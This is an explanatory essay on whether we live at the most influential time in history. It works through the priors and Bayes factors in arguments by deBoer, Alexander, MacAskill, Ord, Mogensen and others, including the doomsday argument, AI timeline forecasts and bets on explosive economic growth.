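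The principle fails here because nobody could have built a nuclear weapon in the Stone Age. Alexander, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, distinguishes three ways events might be spread through history.

| Spread evenly over | Example | Share that falls in one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Asteroid strikes | 0.03% |
| People | The birth of the greatest playwright | about 7% |
| Technological and economic progress | The greatest invention so far | about 15 to 20% |

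The 7 per cent is the share of all humans born so far who are alive now. DeBoer also mentions it to show that the present is less crowded than people suppose, but it is about 200 times his main figure.

For the last row, Alexander starts with the world economy, which grew from about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born to about $120 trillion. Two-thirds of all economic growth, measured in dollars, therefore happened during deBoer's life. Alexander thinks this exaggerates recent progress. Farming might have raised a harvest from 10 bushels to 100, and a new tractor might raise one from 10,000 to 10,100. The tractor adds slightly more bushels but is obviously less important. A logarithmic scale corrects for this by treating every tripling as equal progress, and on that scale about 20 per cent of all progress happened during deBoer's life.

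DeBoer had objected that progress slowed about 50 years ago. Alexander answers by repeating the calculation with total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Even so, he estimates by eye from a published paper that 15 per cent of the logarithmic growth in productivity has happened in deBoer's lifetime. He settles on that figure as the prior probability that the most exciting technological advance so far happened in that time.

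### From a share of progress to a forecast

The economist Robin Hanson defines the singularity as a change in the economy as large as the arrival of farming or industry. Two such changes have happened. If each had a 15 per cent chance of falling within a stretch of progress like deBoer's lifetime, the expected number in that stretch is 2 × 0.15 = 0.30, which is where Alexander gets his prior of roughly 30 per cent. Strictly, an expected number isn't a probability, because two changes could fall in the same stretch. If they arrive independently, at a steady rate per unit of progress:

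P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−0.30) ≈ 0.26

The starting point of the scale matters more than this correction. One tripling is a fifth of all logarithmic growth only if the economy has tripled just five times, which means it began at about half a trillion dollars a year. Foragers couldn't have produced that much, so the scale starts long after the invention of farming, one of the two changes Alexander wants to include. If it starts instead with five million foragers, each living on the equivalent of $400 a year, the economy has grown 60,000-fold and the latest tripling is only 10 per cent of the total logarithmic growth. The expected number of changes then falls to 0.20 and the probability to about 18 per cent.

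Two events are also very little data. If changes of this size arrive at random, observing two gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 7.2 for the long-run average number over the same amount of progress. With Alexander's 15 per cent share, the chance of another one in a lifetime could be anywhere from 4 to 66 per cent.

It is also unclear whether we can use past progress to estimate when the next revolution will come. The Industrial Revolution caused the fast growth that followed it, so recent lifetimes contain a lot of progress partly because a revolution had already happened. Alexander's argument also requires growth to make the next revolution more likely. That is plausible, since a richer world can support more inventors. Foraging lasted hundreds of thousands of years before farming began, and farming lasted only about ten thousand before industry, but two intervals are a weak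 basis for a trend. The 15 per cent figure is also for the roughly 40 years that deBoer had already lived. It would apply to the rest of his life only if the world economy tripled again, to about $360 trillion.

The two writers are also answering different questions. DeBoer asks about the most important period in all of human history, including the future. A longer future leaves more room for something greater, which is why MacAskill's prior that a given period is the most influential is one divided by the number of periods there will be. Alexander asks whether a change as large as farming is coming, however many larger ones follow it. If a third economic revolution came in the 2040s and a much bigger fourth one 5,000 years later, Alexander's event would have happened, and deBoer would still be right that ours was not the most important period.

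Alexander is less sure what to say about extinction. If humanity died out tomorrow, 7 per cent of all the people who had ever lived would have been right to expect the end in their lifetime, so being one of them wouldn't be an incredible coincidence. He recognises that this is not the probability that humanity is about to die out, but suspects that the doomsday argument could be used to calculate that probability. This is possible if we assume SSA and a prior proportional to 1/N. With 100 billion births so far and 125 million more a year, about 6.25 billion people will be born in the next 50 years, and the chance that nobody is born after them is 6.25/106.25, or about 6 per cent. This is close to Alexander's tentative 7 per cent, but it depends on both assumptions.

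### How evidence moves each prior

Alexander doesn't want anyone to put much trust in his 30 per cent figure. The prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is only 0.05 per cent, he says, but if you can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward, you should be almost certain you were born there.

Evidence about AI is less decisive than the sign. We would expect rapid progress before an AI revolution, but we might also see it before AI became a useful and fairly ordinary technology. If what we observe is ten times as probable with a revolution coming as without one, DeBoer's odds go from 1:2,999 to 10:2,999. That is a probability of 0.33 per cent, which happens to be the figure he printed by mistake. Alexander's 30 per cent becomes 81 per cent, and the 18 per cent from starting with foragers becomes 69 per cent.

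To reach even odds, someone with deBoer's prior would need evidence about 3,000 times as probable if the revolution is coming as if it isn't. Someone with Alexander's prior would need a ratio of only 2.3. The same news can therefore leave the first unmoved and nearly convince the second, even if both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

DeBoer's psychological argument doesn't depend on his arithmetic, and part of it is right. Every earlier generation had people who expected the end of the world, and they were all wrong. If people are about as likely to feel that their time is special when it is ordinary as when it is special, the feeling has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and shouldn't change anyone's prior. That is a good reason to ignore the feeling, but not to lower one's estimate of the probability of a revolution.

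Bias can also distort how people judge real evidence. Someone who longs to live at a turning point might treat an impressive new AI model as ten times as probable if a revolution is coming as if one isn't, when the correct ratio is two. That mistake would raise Alexander's prior to 81 per cent instead of 46. DeBoer's warning is most useful against this kind of error. It is much weaker against evidence such as the size of the world economy or the date of the Petrov incident, which don't depend on anyone's sense of importance.

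### What forecasters expected in 2026

Alexander published his own forecasts in June 2026 in *My AI Opinions*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. For these figures he assumes no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause in AI research. He gives even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and economic growth becomes explosive from the late 2030s.

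If AGI by 2045 counts as the third revolution, Alexander has moved from a prior of 30 per cent to a forecast of 75 per cent. That requires a likelihood ratio of 7, slightly less than the 10 assumed above. Someone who began with deBoer's prior would need a ratio of about 9,000 to reach the same forecast.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects faster progress. In April 2026 one of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This would be only a step towards an economic revolution. The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events are moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the group's scenario *AI 2027*. The update's dates assume that development goes as fast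 as is technically feasible.

In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan bets Karnofsky that the world economy won't change drastically by the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to then, the economy is plausibly at least four times as large as in 2024, or at most half as large. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Caplan makes money on average if the chance of either extreme is below one in six. Quadrupling in 20 years would take growth of about 7 per cent a year. The tripling during deBoer's life took about 40 years, at under 3 per cent a year.

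A more recent bet has a harder test and an earlier deadline. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in August, MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person will grow by at least 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. MacAskill's side breaks even at a probability of 20 per cent, so it can expect to gain even if it thinks explosive growth is fairly unlikely. MacAskill can also take this bet while doubting that we live at the most influential time ever, because explosive growth in the 2030s wouldn't rule out a more influential century later.

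Some forecasters who expected slower AI progress have had to revise their views. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, one says he had expected AI to take perhaps twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People still disagree about how much such results should count. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* treats the gap between tidy tasks and messy real-world work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. If success on tidy tasks is only weak evidence of success on messy ones, a medal in mathematics has a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

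### A wager on a normal economy

In February 2026 deBoer offered Alexander a wager that the American economy would remain basically normal until 14 February 2029. In a passage Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer says he chose economic statistics because vague terms such as "AGI" and "the Singularity" let people keep moving the goalposts. *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, on the prediction market Manifold, lists 17 conditions, and deBoer loses if any of them fails. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18 per cent, and inflation-adjusted GDP must be no more than 30 per cent below or 35 per cent above its February 2026 level.

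Alexander proposed ten years instead of three, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer that month. The bet was still unsettled at the time. DeBoer saw the longer period as a retreat from an extravagant claim. That may be a fair criticism of people who predict mass unemployment within a couple of years, but it doesn't fit the forecasts Alexander published in June. He gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, and a 25 per cent chance of taking over half of knowledge work less than three years after it arrives. If those are independent, the chance of both is about 6 per cent. He also says his dates haven't changed since *AI 2027* came out.

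Bettors on Manifold gave deBoer a 61 per cent chance of winning in late February, and Kling gave him about 60 per cent. Much of the doubt came from one condition, that no occupational category in the official statistics may lose half its jobs. Kling points out that a tiny category could shrink that much without wider upheaval. *zeshen's Shortform*, on LessWrong, sides with deBoer on every condition but this one. Bettors in a separate Manifold market, *Will the US economy still be normal*, gave this condition a 71 per cent chance of holding. Together, the two markets imply that if it holds, there is about an 86 per cent chance that all the other 16 conditions will too.

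The wager would be a poor test of the temporal Copernican principle, because both men's estimates make a normal economy in 2029 very likely. Alexander's prior, spread evenly over 40 years, gives about a 2 per cent chance of a new economic revolution in any three-year period, while DeBoer's arithmetic gives about 0.001 per cent. Seeing a normal economy in 2029 would therefore change the odds between the two estimates by only about 2 per cent. If a change as large as farming or industry arrived within those three years, the odds would shift in Alexander's favour by a factor of more than 2,000.

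## MacAskill's case against living at the most influential time

Unlike DeBoer, MacAskill says what would make one period more important than another. He does so because he wants to know whether people who care about the very long run should spend their money on doing good now or invest it for their successors to spend. Money that earns 5 per cent a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so waiting looks better unless today's opportunities are exceptional.

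Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In a 2015 talk he added that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may also be the most critical part of the universe's history. He barely argued that our time is so important, but MacAskill describes two views that would support the claim. On the "time of perils" view, humanity can already destroy itself but is not yet wise enough, or spread out enough, to be safe. On the "value lock-in" view, some technology, most probably superintelligent AI, will soon allow whoever controls it to fix the values that guide civilisation from then on.

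MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good that a unit of resources can do if spent directly at that time instead of invested. Influence therefore depends on knowledge as well as opportunity, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future but had no way of knowing it was not influential. Under this definition, the hinge claim is that history will contain an astronomical number of people and that you and I rank near the very top of them for influence, say in the top million. This is a stronger claim than Parfit's, which was about the next few centuries rather than people alive now. But if influence will peak a century from now, that is a reason to save resources until then.

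### One in a million trillion

Under SSA, your chance of being among the million most influential of N people is a million divided by N. If a galactic future holds a trillion trillion people, that chance is one in a million trillion, slightly less than the chance of drawing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people will ever live, it is one in a hundred million. MacAskill also accepts SIA, which cancels the doomsday argument but doesn't help here, because even given a large population, you still have to ask how likely you are to be among its most influential members.

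Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a likelihood ratio, also called a Bayes factor, of about ten million. MacAskill reckons that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The case for a time of perils or a lock-in consists of informal arguments about things that haven't happened yet. He sees no reason to give such arguments much more weight than one good trial, let alone three million times as much.

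A Bayes factor of three million is easier to reach than it sounds, because Bayes factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen trials with a Bayes factor of 3 each would be enough, since 3^15 is about 14 million. But it is hard to think of 15 independent arguments for living at the hinge of history.

### Two ways to deal a pack of cards

A tiny prior doesn't always prevent belief. If you shuffle a pack and deal all 52 cards face up, the chance of getting exactly that sequence was about 1 in 10^68, yet one look convinces you that you got it. The evidence is as strong as the prior is low. If the cards are in this order, you will almost certainly see this order. If they are in another order, you would have to misread them to see this one, and a misreading could produce so many different sequences that it would almost never produce this one.

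Now suppose the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce this sequence as any other, but somebody may have forgotten to shuffle, and an unshuffled pack would come out in perfect order. Even if you had thought the chance that nobody shuffled was only one in a million, you should now be almost sure of it. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" if it is improbable and there is a reasonably plausible rival explanation for the evidence.

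MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is fishy because bad reasoning would explain why people believe it. Current events are more vivid than past or future ones. People who want the world to take extinction seriously, as he does, also have a motive for finding it likely. One of his examples is Li Si, an ancient Chinese philosopher who urged his ruler to conquer the other feudal lords because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

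MacAskill put numbers on the suspicion in his 2019 forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, where he first set out the argument. Suppose people living at the most influential time would certainly see evidence that they were, and that people in one in a hundred other centuries would see equally strong evidence. The Bayes factor is then 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. He thinks one in a hundred is conservative, given the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the two world wars. If ten of the last hundred centuries seemed the most influential to the people living in them, the factor falls to 10. At the time, he put the probability that we live at the most influential time between 0.1 and 1 per cent, though he said the estimate felt made up.

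This calculation assumes that our evidence is no better than Li Si's. But nobody in the Reformation could point to a weapon that might kill most of humanity. Someone who thinks modern evidence is different in kind can reasonably use a larger factor, though it would have to be about 11,000 to raise the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

### The expected value of 1/N

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's definition describes a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity has an astronomical future, so if you knew it was true, you would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. For Parfit, the hinge is the time when survival is most in doubt. The obvious fix is to say that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which is compatible with a serious risk that there will be very few, but then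 SSA no longer produces a tiny prior.

To see why, let N be the number of centuries in human history. For each possible value n, SSA gives this century a 1/n chance of being the most influential. You then average those chances, weighted by how probable each n is:

P(this century is the most influential) = sum of P(N = n) × 1/n = E(1/N)

The mistake to avoid is working out the expected length first and dividing 1 by it. Suppose you think history is equally likely to last 10,000 centuries or 10 million:

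E(1/N) = 1/2 × 1/10,000 + 1/2 × 1/10,000,000 ≈ 1 in 20,000

1/E(N) = 1/5,005,000 ≈ 1 in 5 million

The second figure is 250 times too low. The expected value of 1/N depends mostly on short futures, even though long ones account for most of the expected length. In Mogensen's own example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last. That alone gives each of them at least a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on, which is 13 orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

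In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill gave civilisation a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years, calculated that this implied at least a million expected centuries, and mistakenly took one in a million as his prior that this century is the most influential. William Kiely, one of the readers who objected, pointed out that if each of the ten billion possible centuries had that prior, the probabilities would add up to 10,000 instead of 1.

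MacAskill accepted the correction and restricted his claim. He now asks how likely it is both that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead, because long futures matter most to someone deciding how to help. In the example above, 99.9 per cent of the 1 in 20,000 probability comes from the short history. The chance that history lasts 10 million centuries and that ours is the most influential of them is only 1 in 20 million.

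Kiely replied that a history may be short *because* people in it chose badly. Humanity might, for example, face one danger this century and be safe forever if it survives. If someone saves her money for later generations instead of helping to prevent the disaster, and it happens, she will have lived in a small world. But her choice mattered as much as any choice could, since she might have made the world a large one. This seems to defeat the restriction where the danger is extinction, but it doesn't where the danger is a lock-in of bad values, because the future is then long whatever she does.

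### A prior that favours early centuries

The philosopher Toby Ord agrees that nobody could overcome a prior as low as MacAskill's but thinks it is the wrong prior. In a reply to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he argues that probability should fall off over time, because extinction or a lock-in can happen only once, and an early one rules out all later ones. Suppose each century has the same chance of such an event, but you have no idea what that chance is and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n centuries without the event, Laplace's law of succession gives:

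P(the event happens in the next century) = 1/(n + 2)

Ord prefers a starting assumption that puts more weight on chances near 0 and near 1, which changes the formula to 1/(2n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the prior is 1 in 4,002 with his formula, compared with 1 in 2,002 with the original. He also thinks we should count people rather than years. He estimates that a twentieth of all humans so far are alive now, which raises the prior to about 2.5 per cent with his formula or 5 per cent with the original.

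With a prior of 5 per cent, ordinary evidence is enough to make it likely that we live at the most influential time. MacAskill's own Bayes factor of 100 raises the probability to 84 per cent. The suspicion that this conclusion is fishy has force only if the prior is already very low.

MacAskill answered that the rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to give herself a 1/2 chance of being the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions would follow. If she knew that there would be exactly three people, the rule would give them:

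1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

But one of the three has to be the strongest, so the total should be 1. He also complained that the answer depends on when you start counting. Starting with civilisation, 50 centuries ago, gives 1 in 52, and starting with the first mammals gives about 1 in 2 million.

Ord replied that he would use the rule only when the population is radically uncertain or when an event at one time prevents the same event later, not for strength or beauty in a known population. This explains the missing quarter, because somebody must be the strongest of three people, but a lock-in might not happen in any of their lifetimes. Counting people also makes the starting date matter less, since early human populations were small.

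However, a lock-in this century wouldn't by itself make us the most influential people ever, because we might be unable to affect it. Ord concedes this, but he thinks that a lock-in this century would make it unsurprising if we were the most influential.

A worse problem is that his rule, Laplace's formula, gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event. Ord admits that this counts against his prior. A later comment suggests treating the choice of prior as uncertain too, and using the quiet centuries as evidence about it. Suppose you begin with equal confidence in Ord's rule and in a rival on which a lock-in was practically impossible until now and still is. The quiet centuries favour the rival by about 2,000 to 1, and the chance of a lock-in this century drops to about 1 in 4 million. If you count by people rather than centuries, which gives 20 periods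 instead of 2,000, the chance drops only to about 1 in 500. Ord grants that this approach would lessen or remove the effect he relied on.

### What we already know about our position

MacAskill's prior is for someone who has no idea where in history they live. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that we do know, and that most of what is surprising about our situation is how early we live. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance of being among the first hundred billion is one in ten trillion. About a tenth of those hundred billion are alive now. So living in the most influential century would be only about ten times as surprising as living this early, and MacAskill takes it for granted that we live this early.

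A calculation makes the point more precise. Suppose you are 99 per cent confident that the most influential person in history is equally likely to be any of the trillion trillion. You give the other 1 per cent to the idea that influence belongs to the beginning, and that this person is somewhere among the first 200 billion. On both ideas, you had the same tiny chance of having your actual birth rank, so under SSA learning it leaves the 1 per cent alone. About 12.5 billion people will be born in a century at the current rate, so:

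P(the most influential person is born this century) ≈ 0.01 × 12.5/200 ≈ 1 in 1,600

If you had been certain that every position was equally likely, the answer would have been 1 in 80 trillion. It therefore depends almost entirely on whether early people are especially influential, and SSA has no bearing on that. They might be, for example because a small population on one planet can die out far more easily than one spread over many stars that can no longer reach each other.

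The evidence that we are early resembles the random-looking cards, because no plausible mistake would produce all the dates, fossils and population records we have. If the future is long, that evidence has already overcome odds of trillions to one against our being early. Shlegeris thinks anyone who still finds the situation suspicious should question whether the future is long, or whether we are where we seem to be, before doubting that early people have influence.

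Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2021 that every view of humanity's future is strange. If we begin to settle the galaxy this century, we live at an extraordinary moment. If we begin in 100,000 years, we still live in the first ten-thousandth of a civilisation that lasts a billion years. If we never do, something must permanently stop a species that went from farming to spaceflight in about ten thousand years. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the hinge claim just because it sounds wild, but it doesn't show that the three views are equally improbable. Leslie would say that a short future is the least strange of them, since it makes our position ordinary.

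MacAskill accepts much of this. He says living on a single planet should greatly raise the probability of the hinge claim, because any resources we have are a large share of the total and anyone can communicate with almost anyone else. But asteroids threaten us very little, and living on two planets would do little to protect us from a hostile superintelligence. We may also stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, in which case our century is one of many with the same advantages.

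MacAskill finds the argument from economic growth stronger. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth like ours must be brief. He says that if there is even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, we should put a probability of at least 10 per cent on it falling within our 10,000 years. Spread evenly over a hundred centuries, that gives 0.1 per cent for this century, which is at the bottom of the range he gave in 2019. He has therefore used an informal argument to move from a prior of one in millions or less to about one in a thousand.

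The remaining dispute is over why the peak should be now and not some time in the next few thousand years. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* notes that if there will be one 20-year period in the next 1,000 years when spending beats saving, the prior that we are in it is a modest 1 in 50.

| Starting point | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
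| Most influential of 10 million centuries | 1 in 10 million | about 1.1 million |
| Equal credence in 10,000 and 10 million centuries | 1 in 20,000 | about 2,200 |
| Ord's first formula, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | about 220 |
| 10% spread over 10,000 years of fast growth | 1 in 1,000 | 111 |
| One 20-year period in the next 1,000 years | 1 in 50 | about 5 |
| Ord's first formula, counting people | 1 in 20 | about 2 |

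(The rows concern slightly different claims. Ord's are about a pivotal event, and the 20-year period is about when to spend.)

### Has influence been rising?

MacAskill's second argument is meant to work whatever your prior. An educated European in 1600 who wanted to improve the distant future would have believed that witches can summon storms and that mice arise from piles of straw, regarded slavery as natural, and had no idea how long the future might be. We would prefer that he had passed his money on to us. The same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1970, before scientists had described nuclear winter and before population ethics was a serious field. Influence has risen mainly because knowledge has grown. Knowledge will presumably keep growing, so our successors should be more influential than we are.

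The past trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because we should expect influence to have risen up to now whether it peaks this century or in 500 years. The trend is evidence against a peak in the past, but it doesn't help distinguish between these two possibilities. The argument therefore depends on the further claim that growing knowledge will outweigh everything else, and that claim fails if a lock-in leaves future people with nothing important to decide.

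Opportunities can also get worse as more people pursue them. A long comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* points out that founding a field of research achieves far more per person than expanding it by 1 per cent later. Someone who helped start modern science in 1600 might have achieved a great deal. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* doubts whether there is moral progress, since recent societies may seem better to us only because they think more as we do. If so, our successors may spend the money we leave them on things we would hate.

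Mogensen finds the definition of influence too unclear to support the argument. MacAskill says that expected good should be judged by *our* probabilities, yet he calls people in 1600 less influential because of what *they* didn't know. Mogensen adds that mistaken moral beliefs reduce only the good people are likely to choose, not the good they could do. Mogensen suggests fixing the definition by asking what people in the past would have chosen, given their own beliefs, if they had tried to do the most good, and then judging the value of the result by our beliefs.

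He sees no similarly easy way to fix the distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. If investment meant using resources now for the sake of the distant future, everything that people with MacAskill's priorities do would be investment, leaving no spending to compare it with.

This distinction matters because compound growth makes early savers powerful. Shlegeris points out that if money can grow for thousands of years, people alive now have far better opportunities than nearly everyone who comes later. A principle that rules out our being special would rule that out too. MacAskill avoids this problem only by leaving investment out of his definition of influence.

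Mogensen also notices that the second argument conflicts with the first. The second argument's claim, that we are more influential than anyone before us, is also improbable under SSA. If we count by centuries, the prior is about 1 in 2,000. If a few comparisons with 1600 and 1970 are enough to overcome that prior, informal arguments can be stronger evidence than MacAskill allowed.

### MacAskill's view since 2025

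In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that he had changed his view on when advanced AI will arrive, and that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. Asked about his old scepticism, he contrasted two ways of forecasting. One is to assume that broad trends will continue and that no time is special. The other is to try to understand the mechanisms at work, even when they imply a break with the trend. He had informally compared the two for years, and thought the second had done better on Covid, solar power and AI.

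This undermines his earlier premise that people reason badly about such things. But a handful of remembered successes is a weak test, and he said he wished he had done it more formally. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, tend not to share his new views. His other reason was that investment is taking AI from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He thinks this makes the next five or ten years "a special time".

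In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (August 2025), MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly how widely the possible outcomes differ in value, to fall by about a third this century. Most of the fall would come from things other than extinction or an AI takeover. His summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, lists AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and the settlement of space among the possible causes. He thinks such changes are fairly likely within our lifetimes but isn't very confident.

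If 10 million centuries each settled an equal share of the future, ours would settle one ten-millionth. A third is more than three million times that share. Settling a third would still fall short of the claim MacAskill rejected in 2020, because two-thirds would remain open and a later century might settle more than ours. People alive now might also have little control over how their third turns out.

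William MacAskill's page at Forethought, the research group where he now works, lists articles from January 2026 on an international project to develop AGI and on a global convention to govern an intelligence explosion. It also lists *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, which he wrote with Mia Taylor that month. The title suggests that he still doesn't take it for granted that people have more influence if AI arrives soon.

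## Whether our apparent importance is evidence of early extinction

MacAskill thinks we probably aren't among the most influential people ever, because that would be too great a coincidence. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, considers another way to avoid the coincidence. If humanity dies out soon, the people alive now will be a fairly large share of everyone who ever lived, and it isn't very surprising to belong to a large share. Our importance would then be evidence that few people will come after us. Mogensen calls this argument Doomsday Redux and says that others had already discussed the basic idea informally.

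### The premises

Mogensen's argument needs four assumptions:

1. We live in the time of perils, after which humanity will either be extinct or survive for a very long time at almost no risk.
2. People alive during this period can affect which of these happens, so they are more important than anyone before or after them.
3. The number of these important people is the same whether or not humanity survives. Mogensen puts it at 10 billion.
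4. SSA is correct.

The birth-rank argument also relies on SSA, but its evidence is your place in the order of births. Mogensen's evidence is your importance, which enters his argument through the second premise. The first premise leaves open whether humanity survives. Mogensen later insisted, in his reply to MacAskill, that a claim about the hinge of history should do the same.

Mogensen measures a person's importance by how much her actions might change the total value of human history, for better or worse. For each action open to her, he weights the size of each possible change by its probability on her evidence and adds up the results. Her importance is the highest total. Someone who campaigns for nuclear disarmament has only a tiny chance of preventing extinction, but the number of lives at stake is enormous. Mogensen quotes Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk by a millionth of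 a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Earlier generations couldn't foresee how their actions would affect human survival, and later ones will have much less at stake.

On this definition, a person who could have helped to prevent extinction but didn't try is as important as one who succeeded. This makes the third premise possible, because the same 10 billion people can count as important in a history that ends early and in one that doesn't.

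### Five per cent or 0.005 per cent

Take the earlier totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans, and call the 10 billion important people pivotal. Under SSA:

P(you are pivotal given total N) = 10 billion/N

That is 5 per cent for the smaller total and 0.005 per cent for the larger one, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. A prior of 1 per cent for the smaller total therefore rises to 91 per cent, as it did with birth rank. With Mogensen's totals of 100 billion and 100 trillion, his prior of 5 per cent rises to 98 per cent.

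The number of pivotal people doesn't affect the ratio, as long as it is the same in both histories. In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Harris points out that a billion or 100 million would give the same result, because a smaller group is a proportionally smaller share of both totals. But if extinction cut the time of perils short, so that the smaller total included only 5 billion pivotal people, the ratio would fall to 500.

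Mogensen also has to assume that people in the distant future belong to your reference class. If they were too different from us to include, the pivotal people would make up about the same share of the class whether or not humanity died out early. Bostrom rejects the birth-rank argument partly because it depends on such choices. Mogensen isn't persuaded, because anyone who learns from frequencies has to choose a class to measure them in, and often can't fully justify the choice. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to include people in the distant future.

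### The same argument under SIA

As in the birth-rank case, SIA first lowers the odds for the smaller total from 1 to 99 to 1 to 99,000. Learning that you are pivotal then brings them back to 1 to 99. For any total N:

prior × N × 10 billion/N = prior × 10 billion

The number of pivotal people is 10 billion for every total, so it cancels and leaves the prior. If there were 5 billion pivotal people in the short history and 10 billion in the long one, learning that you are pivotal would make you favour the long history slightly more than before, at odds of 1 to 198. But you also know which pivotal person you are. You are twice as likely to be any particular one if there are 5 billion of them as you are if there are 10 billion, so the odds return to 1 to 99.

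On this calculation, Olum's reply to the birth-rank argument works just as well against Mogensen's argument. Mogensen disagrees. He thinks SIA can help defeat the birth-rank argument but has no effect left by the time you consider your importance.

### Why Mogensen thinks SIA is already used up

Mogensen's argument starts from Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who uses SIA to favour the more crowded cosmos by a trillion to one. Following Monton, Mogensen replies that even this philosopher knows "I am here now". Whichever theory is correct, she is the only person at that point in space and time. Under SSA, she is a trillion times as likely to find herself there if the cosmos contains a trillionth as many observers. This cancels the trillion-to-one factor from SIA, so she has to wait for the experiment to find out which theory is correct.

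But you also know that you are here now, and knowing this cancels the effect of SIA for human history too. If your birth rank then counted as further evidence, it would favour an early end by 1,000 to 1, restoring the doomsday argument.

Mogensen answers that your birth rank isn't further evidence. Your location favours the short history only if somebody occupies that location in the short history. It therefore already implies that you were born before everyone who exists only in the long history, and your exact rank adds nothing to this. He compares it to hearing a witness report that a mugger wore a blue jumper. The report implies a weaker claim, that the mugger had a blue jumper on or else was a green elephant, but this weaker claim adds no evidence about the mugger. Mogensen takes the link between location and birth rank from Bradley, who used it to defend the doomsday argument.

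Mogensen argues that importance differs from location because "I am here now" doesn't imply that you are important. Discovering that you are important therefore gives you new evidence, which favours early extinction by 1,000 to 1. You can't cancel this evidence with the self-indication assumption (SIA), because your location has already cancelled SIA's effect, and using SIA again would count it twice.

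### Counting the same evidence twice

Mogensen is right that you should count SIA only once, but in his own figures he counts the evidence for an early end twice. A fact that is new to you favours one hypothesis only if it is more probable on that hypothesis than on the other, *given what you already know*.

On Mogensen's account, you already know that you are among the first 100 billion people when you learn that you are important. In both the short history and the long one, 10 billion of those 100 billion people, or 10 per cent, are important, so learning that you are one of them should leave the odds unchanged. Mogensen gets his ratio of 1,000 by comparing the number of important people with everyone who will ever live, including trillions of later people, even though you already know that you aren't one of those later people.

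He could avoid this by denying that you can tell from your location that you are early. But then he would lose his reason for rejecting the birth-rank argument.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives a simpler example of how to combine two facts about yourself. One hypothesis is that the universe contains ten minds, nine human and one artificial. The other is that it contains a hundred, half of them human. You learn that you are human, which moves even odds to 9 to 5 in favour of the smaller universe. You then learn that your name is George, as it is for three of the nine humans in the smaller universe and 25 of the 50 in the larger one. Because you already know you are human, you compare 3/9 with 25/50, and the odds become 6 to 5. You get the same answer by taking both facts together and comparing 3/10 with 25/100. If you took the Georges as a share of all minds after updating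 on being human, you would count the fact that you are human twice and get odds of about 2 to 1.

The table applies both methods to the totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion. It gives the odds for the smaller total.

| After taking into account | Pivotal people as a share of early people | Pivotal people as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| the ordinary evidence | 1 to 99 | 1 to 99 |
| SIA | 1 to 99,000 | 1 to 99,000 |
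| that you are here now, and so early | 1 to 99 | 1 to 99 |
| that you are pivotal | 1 to 99 | 1,000 to 99 |

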